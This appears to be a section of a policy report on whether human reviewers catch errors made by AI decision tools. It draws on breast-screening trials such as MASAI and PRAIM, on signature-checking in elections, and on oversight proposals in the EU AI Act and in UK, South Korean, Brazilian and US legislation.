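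### Asking for a reason

Some agencies require staff to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before overriding an algorithm. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. It could easily backfire, since tired staff can avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the algorithm.

An office could instead ask clerks to give a reason when they agree with the AI. Before confirming a "mismatch" mark, the clerk would have to name the features that differ, such as the slant or the shape of a capital letter. Little direct evidence supports this remedy, and *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found forcing techniques made automation bias worse. If each reason took ten seconds, 2,000 envelopes would take about five and a half more hours, and clerks might soon paste in the same phrase every time. It makes more sense to ask for reasons only where agreement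 would harm someone, such as by delaying a voter's ballot.

### Explanations and confidence signals

A 2023 study found no clear evidence that explaining an AI's answer helps reviewers spot its bad reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance.

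Other tests suggest that explanations often make advice more persuasive, whether or not the advice is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who were wrong at first adopted the AI's correct answer in 77% of cases when they thought a cited source supported it, and in 34% when they did not. Physicians were also more likely to accept wrong answers when a source seemed to support those answers.

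The format of an explanation also matters. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, reported in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most, while lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. For example, a clerk can check at a glance whether an envelope has no signature, but if the explanation is that the pen pressure looks unusual, he still has to do nearly all the work of judging the signature himself.

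Software can also show how likely it is to be wrong. In the trial where reliability warnings improved AI-trained physicians' scores, the physicians saw the AI's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Reading the signal takes almost no time, but somebody has to check the colours against real results. If 80 of 1,000 "green" outputs turned out to be wrong, the signal would make reviewers more likely to miss errors. Reviewers must also learn to use the signal, since the less experienced French pathologists ignored low confidence scores on cancers the AI had missed.

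### Training and planted errors

The Pakistani physicians' 20-hour course did not stop them from following faulty advice. Green cites evidence that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but can't eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. One weakness of a course is that, once back at work, people seldom find out which of their decisions were wrong.

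Planted test cases could provide that feedback and measure each reviewer's catch rate. An election office might proceed as follows:

1. It collects pairs of signatures whose origin it knows, for example from staff volunteers.
2. It gives some pairs a wrong software mark and others a correct one.
3. It adds a few pairs to each clerk's normal queue every week, without identifying them.
4. It removes them before they can affect a letter or a ballot count.
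5. It tells the clerk which ones he got wrong and records both rates.

If a clerk corrects 18 of 30 wrong marks, his measured catch rate is 60%, but his true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. If ten clerks correct 180 of 300, the range for the office narrows to roughly 54–65%. The office would therefore learn whether its process works long before it could fairly rank its staff. Testing each clerk on 30 wrong and 30 correct marks would take two hours, at two minutes per mark.

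Evans and colleagues similarly slipped cancer cases into radiologists' normal work, but they were not testing responses to AI. Published trials that plant wrong AI outputs in live clinical or election work are hard to find. Hospitals can begin with simulations, which are safer for patients, although staff know they are being tested. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* suggests that language models could write realistic cases cheaply enough for large tests before a tool goes into use.

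### A second reviewer

Adding another person can make results better or worse, depending on what happens when the two disagree. Take the earlier program that gets 50 of 1,000 scans wrong, and reviewers who each catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct results. If they work independently, the rule for disagreements has these effects:

| Who can change a result | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors at the end |
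|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Either of two reviewers | 32 | 38 | 56 |
| Two reviewers, only if both object | 8 | Fewer than 1 | 42 |

Letting either reviewer change a result catches the most errors but produces the most mistakes overall. It may still be the best rule if the errors it catches are missed cancers. Real reviewers also miss some of the same errors, so a second reviewer usually adds less than these figures suggest.

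Breast screening programs often discuss disagreements at a meeting. In ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial that added AI to two radiologists, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Mammograms that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This combination outperformed the two radiologists alone, but it requires two full readings and a meeting, which a small hospital may not be able to staff.

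### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Software can also handle the clear cases and leave the rest to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a set of plausible answers. If the set contains only one answer, the software uses it, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this restricted choice led to more accurate decisions.

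The savings can be large, but errors the software makes with high confidence never reach a reviewer. The restriction can also prevent a reviewer from choosing the correct diagnosis if the software has wrongly left it out. A hospital using this method would need to check a sample of the cases the software decided alone.

### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

The best evidence on dividing work between people and AI comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial and Germany's PRAIM study changed that arrangement in different ways.

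*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MASAI trial, which compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading among 105,934 randomly assigned women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1–9, about 92% of the total, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to reveal the AI's marks on the image only at the end of their reading.

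The researchers intended the scores to create a "beneficial bias", with radiologists searching harder where cancer was likely and raising fewer false alarms where it was rare. The radiologists had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the software put in that group, so they did not simply follow the software.

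AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group, and added only seven false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm. The number of readings fell by 44%. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, puts each reading at 30 to 60 seconds, so the reduction would save about 400 to 800 hours over the trial's 20 months. According to the same study, even halving the readings has only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they have many other tasks.

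Detecting more cancers is less useful if screening still misses dangerous ones. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93). The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Of all cancers found at screening or before the next round, screening detected 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups.

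*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites in which two radiologists still read every mammogram. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the software. The software labelled 59% of that group's mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert prompting a second look, but only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear.

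| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Who got AI | Decided at random | Decided by the radiologists |
| Radiologists per mammogram with AI | One for most, two for high risk | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, adjusted |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3, adjusted |
| Effect on workload | 44% fewer readings | Same number of readings, but "normal" ones were quicker |

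The German figures needed adjusting because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the "normal" mammograms with it and then switched to their old program for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this statistically and tested the correction in several ways, but MASAI's result is more reliable because it used random assignment.

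PRAIM's alerts reversed the usual roles by having software check radiologists' decisions. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also sent 8,032 mammograms that the software had labelled "normal" for further discussion. They recalled 1,905 of those women, 20 of whom had cancer. Recalls after an accepted alert found about one cancer for every three women recalled, compared with one for every 95 after a "normal" label.

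The researchers also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms. The detection advantage over ordinary screening would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, recalls would have been 15% lower than in ordinary screening, and readings would have fallen by more than half. But the cancers that radiologists found in 20 women with "normal" mammograms would have been missed.

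Neither study isolates how well radiologists correct AI. MASAI changed the number of readers, the information they had and the marks on the image at the same time, and neither study had a group in which AI decided alone. The PRAIM researchers also did not yet know how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, or how many remained among the "normal" mammograms, so the 20 they found can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

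A hospital can't assume that a different division of work would do as well as the one in MASAI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect for MASAI and two other trials but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening*, a retrospective study of 306,839 mammograms, AI saved roughly 40% of the work whether it was used as a second reader or to sort mammograms, but detection stayed at about its existing level instead of rising as it did in MASAI.

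### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Green thinks improving individual reviewers misses a deeper problem. If an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Adding a reviewer instead makes a faulty tool look safe. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's precision but answered critics by calling it a "second opinion". The agency's leaders can then take credit for the tool's successes and blame front-line staff for its failures. Better review also wouldn't fix every tool, because some would be unjust even if accurate.

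He proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to explain in a written report why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, given how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how well the algorithm performs. It would then test the planned oversight, first with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that bars city departments from using surveillance technology without the council's approval. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

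For signature software, this would mean that before the county sent any voter a letter, it had to show how many wrong marks its clerks catch, rather than finding out after an election.

One objection is that trials can require too many resources. MASAI needed about 100,000 women, and a county with ten clerks can't run anything comparable. Delay can also harm patients if they wait years for a tool that would have found their cancers. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, argue that officials need not guarantee perfection and should compare digital systems with the imperfect human processes they would replace. In MASAI, for example, ordinary double reading missed about a quarter of the cancers known by the end of follow-up.

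This is a good reply to anyone who demands flawless oversight, but Green doesn't demand it. He asks whether the algorithm improves human decisions and whether people can oversee it. Coglianese and Lai disagree with him less than it first appears, since they also want officials to ask, case by case, whether a system would bring "demonstrable improvements over the status quo".

A hospital may do better with AI than without it even if its reviewers correct nothing, because the software is good. To justify relying on the reviewers as a safeguard, the hospital also has to compare their final decisions with what the AI would have decided alone. This need not be expensive. The provider could run one large trial for all its customers, and each hospital or county could then test its own staff with a few dozen shared cases. The test would take each reviewer about two hours, and an organisation that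 can't spare that time probably can't support careful review.

### Records that would show whether oversight works

A hospital or election office could keep:

- the AI's output, the reviewer's own judgement if she gave one first, and the final decision;
- the time spent on each case and the number of cases per shift;
- catch rates and false override rates from planted cases, with misses and false alarms counted separately;
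- the number of alerts the software triggered, showed and persuaded reviewers to accept, as in PRAIM;
- later evidence of the right answer, such as interval cancers or voters who proved that a signature was theirs, including for a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI;
- the software version in use, and test results from before and after each update;
- what managers changed when the results were poor.

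## What have parliaments proposed, and would it fix the weaknesses found?

Most parliamentary proposals would have a person with some authority oversee an AI system. Few address how much time that person has, and none of the main ones requires a hospital or election office to find out how many errors the person catches. The European Parliament came closest to regulating reviewers' working conditions in 2023, but negotiators dropped part of its proposal.

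### What the European Parliament wanted in 2023

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not treat any election system as high-risk. The European Parliament added some in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The amendments had no legal force, because Parliament still had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

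Parliament added systems intended to influence how people vote to the high-risk list, and that entry became point 8(b) almost word for word. It also added the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but the final law leaves them out. The final law also omits software that maintains voter lists or checks signatures, but negotiators did not remove it, because Parliament had not listed it. In health, Parliament added emergency patient triage to an entry that had covered only the dispatch of emergency services, and the final law keeps this addition in point 5(d).

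Parliament also rewrote the oversight duties.

| Subject | Parliament's 2023 amendments | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the design | Systems must "be effectively overseen" | Systems "can be effectively overseen" |
| What overseers need | AI literacy, training, authority, support and "necessary resources" | Competence, training, authority and support |
| After an incident | Oversight must allow a thorough investigation | No such requirement in Article 14 |
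| Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights | Nearly all deployers of systems listed in Annex III | Mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |

The word "can" bears on the unsettled question of whether Article 14 requires oversight to work or only to be possible. A provider could argue that lawmakers considered the stronger wording and chose the weaker one. That argument isn't conclusive, because lawmakers kept the word "effectively" and may have thought that a software company cannot promise how a hospital's nurses will behave.

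The loss of the phrase "necessary resources" probably matters more for the triage nurse with 40 seconds per patient, because time and staff are resources in the ordinary sense. An inspector can still argue that a rushed nurse lacks the "support" that Article 26 requires, but a hospital's lawyers could dispute that more easily. Even Parliament's wording set no minimum time.

Narrowing the impact assessment mostly affects elections. Parliament's text would have required a political party to describe its oversight arrangements before using a persuasion chatbot, but the final law probably does not require the party to tell a regulator anything about them in advance.

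### The 2026 omnibus

By 2026 a newly elected Parliament was more interested in making the Act easier to comply with. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* reported that the first parliamentary draft on the Digital Omnibus made only minor changes to the Commission's proposal. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reported that members argued the Act's obligations could be less stringent for products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

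The negotiated text kept the fixed start dates that Parliament wanted, but it kept Parliament's lighter treatment of products mainly for machinery. The European Parliament reported that it approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with abstentions rising to 174.

The final regulation did not change the wording of Article 14. MEPs had mainly argued about when the oversight duty should start and which products it should cover, whereas in 2023 Parliament had tried to strengthen the duty itself.

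### Resolutions on democracy and on health workers

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in European integration on 12 November 2026, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). The resolution is not binding (Haberler, *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti*, 2026), and the oversight it calls for concerns the EU's own institutions, not hospitals or election offices.

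MEPs accepted that AI can help make and evaluate EU law, but insisted that its use in the institutions stay "subject to human oversight", according to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). They also said AI must not replace human political responsibility or produce purely automated political decisions. In the March draft, the European Parliament's *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the only condition was that such AI remain "human-centred", so MEPs seem to have strengthened this part.

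For elections, they called for regular parliamentary assessments of AI's risks and for reform of European electoral law. The draft explains that the current rules are too fragmented to deal with AI. But reform would be slow, because every member state must agree and governments are in no hurry. The changes they made to the same law in 2018 still had not taken effect at the 2024 European elections. The law also covers only elections to the European Parliament, so it would not have given anyone the power to act against keus.nl, the faulty Dutch voting aid for municipal elections.

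The more promising idea for oversight is an AI observatory inside Parliament, which would help committees evaluate AI laws once they are in force. It could examine whether people can catch errors made by systems that comply with Article 14. But according to the draft's explanatory statement, the observatory would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. If a hospital had never tested whether its reviewers catch errors, it would have no results to share, and the observatory could not order it to run the tests.

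Another own-initiative resolution asks the Commission to act on Europe's shortage of health workers, but does not bind it. Parliament's employment and health committees approved the report behind it on 3 June 2026 by 85 votes to three, with two abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on European Commission for ambitious strategy to tackle health staff*. Parliament has since adopted a text, and the European Parliament's *Procedure File* (2026) lists the procedure as completed.

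In *EU health policy in the spotlight*, the trade union confederation CESI welcomed the committees' report for its principle that AI should support health professionals and not replace them, with "human in command" arrangements. On its own, that wording may change as little as Italy's similar rule.

The same report also calls for safe staffing, working conditions that retain staff and more investment in training. These measures may improve the oversight of AI more than the report's sentence about AI, because a nurse whose ward has enough staff has time to examine the patient before she looks at the software's answer.

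### Britain: more than a "human in the loop"

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in its report of 14 September 2026 that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human involvement or intervention. The committee wants stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK's data protection law, according to its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

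The committee's summary does not define meaningful involvement, but the criteria in the ICO's draft guidance already largely do. Putting those criteria into an Act would make them harder for a court to disregard and for a future regulator to weaken. It might also limit ministers' power to decide what counts as meaningful. But an Act that copied the criteria would still lack a minimum review time and any test of whether the reviewer notices errors.

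The committee's proposals on regulators go further. The committee found that British law applies to AI mainly when someone uses it, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. It also found that regulators cannot test a system before it is released or block one that poses unacceptable risks. It therefore called for a new AI Bill, a single independent oversight body with power to impose sanctions, and prior approval for some systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

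Prior approval could address the main weakness in the oversight rules. Before approving triage software, a regulator could require a trial testing whether nurses catch planted errors, or it could accept a document describing who the nurses are. The proposal would let regulators demand evidence, but the bill or a later code of practice would have to specify what evidence.

The British government does not seem ready to legislate soon. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

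### A treaty, South Korea and Brazil

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is an international agreement with broad provisions on oversight. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel, Ukraine and the United States, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

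The convention binds states that ratify it. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks, and each state decides what is adequate. Article 5 requires states to protect their democratic processes. Where AI significantly affects human rights, Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards, and the explanatory report gives the example of human review of a decision before or after it takes effect. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but states can address risks from other companies by other means.

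A European Parliament report (2026) described the Council of Europe's AI convention as applying existing obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI. That could help patients and voters in countries with no AI law, but it adds little in the EU, where Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are already more specific.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The Act regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in healthcare and medical devices, but it does not name elections. Under Article 34, businesses that provide high-impact systems must arrange human management and supervision, plan how to manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, and keep records of these measures. The article does not specify what a supervisor must know or how much time they need.

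The Korean duty also falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. A hospital that uses a purchased diagnostic program may count as a "user", in which case the Act would place the duty on the supplier and would not address the radiologist's workload. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. For election campaigns, South Korea relies instead on its election law, which bans deepfake campaign material in the 90 days before a vote and does not require a reviewer.

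Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's version treats software that assists diagnosis or medical procedures as high-risk if it poses a relevant risk to people's physical or mental integrity. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. Those responsible for oversight must be able to intervene, but the bill appears to excuse developers and users from human oversight where it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, if they adopt effective alternatives.

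That exception has some merit, because a hospital could use it to skip a pointless approval step and spend the money on better testing. But a hospital could also use it to avoid paying for reviewers, so much depends on who decides whether the alternative is effective.

The right to request a review has a different weakness, which is that the affected person has to find the error. The American insurance cases suggest that few people would ask for a review. If one in 20 people who received a wrong decision asked, even perfect reviewers would correct no more than 5% of the errors.

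### Bills in the US Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed rules for AI in both health and elections, but the proposals take different directions. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would have required the federal Election Assistance Commission to write guidelines on the risks and uses of AI in running elections. The guidelines would have covered the kind of administrative software that the EU's high-risk list mostly omits, but they would have been voluntary. A Senate committee unanimously approved the bill in May 2024, but Congress never passed it.

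The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs without a human prescriber if the state permits it and the FDA has authorised the system. Unlike most oversight laws, it would force regulators to ask how well the software performs alone. But authorisation would not show whether the software alone does better than a doctor using it, and the decision to keep the doctor should depend on that comparison.

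### Which proposals would help reviewers catch errors?

The table compares what the main proposals would give the reviewer. The entries for the November resolution, the health-workforce report and the British committee are based on published summaries.

| Proposal | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Independence | Measured performance | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's 2023 amendments | Yes | Yes | Implied by "resources" | Yes | No | No | Investigation after incidents |
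| AI Act as adopted | Yes | Yes | Perhaps implied by "support" | Yes | No | No | Monitoring and logs |
| Resolution of November 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Evaluation of AI laws |
| Health-workforce report | "Human in command" | More training | Safe staffing | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
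| UK committee report | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | For people affected | Not specified | Not specified | Monitoring by a new regulator |
| Council of Europe convention | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | For people affected | Not specified | Not specified | Supervision by national bodies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Explanation of results | Not specified | Not specified | Records |
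| Brazil's bill, Senate version | Power to intervene | Not specified | Not specified | For people affected | Not specified | Not specified | Impact assessment |

The most striking gap is in measured performance. An institution could comply with any of these texts without knowing its reviewers' catch rate or false override rate. The column for independence is equally empty.

Parliament's 2023 text and the staffing demands in the health-workforce report are the most likely to change how reviewers work, because both could give reviewers more time. Extra time alone might not help them catch many more errors, but a nurse who barely has time to read the software's answer can't judge the case herself first.

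South Korea's Act, the convention and the November resolution mainly require that oversight exist. An institution could comply by assigning someone to the task, and the general wording of these texts would not make that person better at it. The British committee rejected this minimal approach in principle, but whether its proposals would help reviewers catch more errors depends on what a regulator requires before approving a system.

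The European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group have proposed something closer to measurement. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November 2026, they recommended stronger testing and human oversight for high-risk AI, evaluations independent of the companies, and learning from failures and "near misses". A wrong triage level that a nurse corrects in time is a near miss. Collecting such cases would show where the software fails, but planted errors would still be needed to measure what share of the errors nurses catch, because nobody would report the ones the nurses failed to notice.

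### Would easier lawsuits help?

Some MEPs want to improve protection through liability. They called on the Commission to revive the AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025, but the Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

Under the Commission's 2022 proposal for that directive, a person harmed by a high-risk system could have tried to show in court that its design did not allow the effective human oversight that Article 14 requires. If they succeeded and the other conditions were met, the court could have presumed that this failure caused the system's harmful output, which would have made the claim easier to prove. Providers would therefore have had a financial reason to test their oversight measures before selling the software.

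But the proposal would have done little for patients whose doctor took AI advice. Its recitals excluded cases where the AI only supplied information or advice and a person's own assessment and action caused the harm. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to the person, so proving the cause is no harder than it would be without AI.

The experiments on clinicians cast doubt on that reasoning. In the British mammography study, readers seem to have overlooked cancers they could find alone because the software missed them. The exclusion would also have rewarded a company for keeping a person between its software and the patient, even if that person rarely caught an error. Anyone reviving the proposal would need to change the exclusion to support meaningful oversight.

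### The case against stronger duties

In a September 2025 speech, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank and author of an influential 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, proposed pausing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those in health, until Europe better understood their drawbacks. He was concerned that the rules would hold back innovation. The industry group MedTech Europe and the legal scholar Raposo make related complaints about duplicated checks and excessive demands.

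Even supporters of new rules accept part of this argument. The British committee wants lighter requirements for low-risk systems and no unjustified burdens on business. MEPs included a similar warning about innovation and competitiveness in their November resolution. In the October debate that Soares describes, MEPs broadly agreed on international cooperation but disagreed on how far governments should regulate AI and how much responsibility its developers should bear.

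Real oversight may also cost more than lawmakers assumed. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that human oversight would cost the user of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If a nurse's time costs €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours, or two minutes for each of 6,000 patients. In an emergency department with 50,000 patients a year, two minutes for each would cost about €67,000.

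The nurse would have to assess those patients even without the software, so most of that time is not extra work created by regulation. But a hospital that buys the software to save her time would lose much of that saving. If hospitals decided not to buy it for that reason, patients could miss out on a tool that would have improved their care. Small hospitals would be affected most, because large ones can spread the cost of training and testing over more patients.

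These are good reasons to avoid duties that require a fixed number of people. For example, a law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram would have prohibited the single readings in Sweden's MASAI trial, which found more cancers with less work. The objection is much weaker against a duty to measure results, because a hospital could use one reader if it showed that one was enough.

Another problem with Draghi's proposed pause is that Europe will learn about the drawbacks and benefits of oversight only if somebody measures them in the meantime. The omnibus gave providers and hospitals over a year more to prepare, but it did not require any of them to use that time to test whether their reviewers catch errors.
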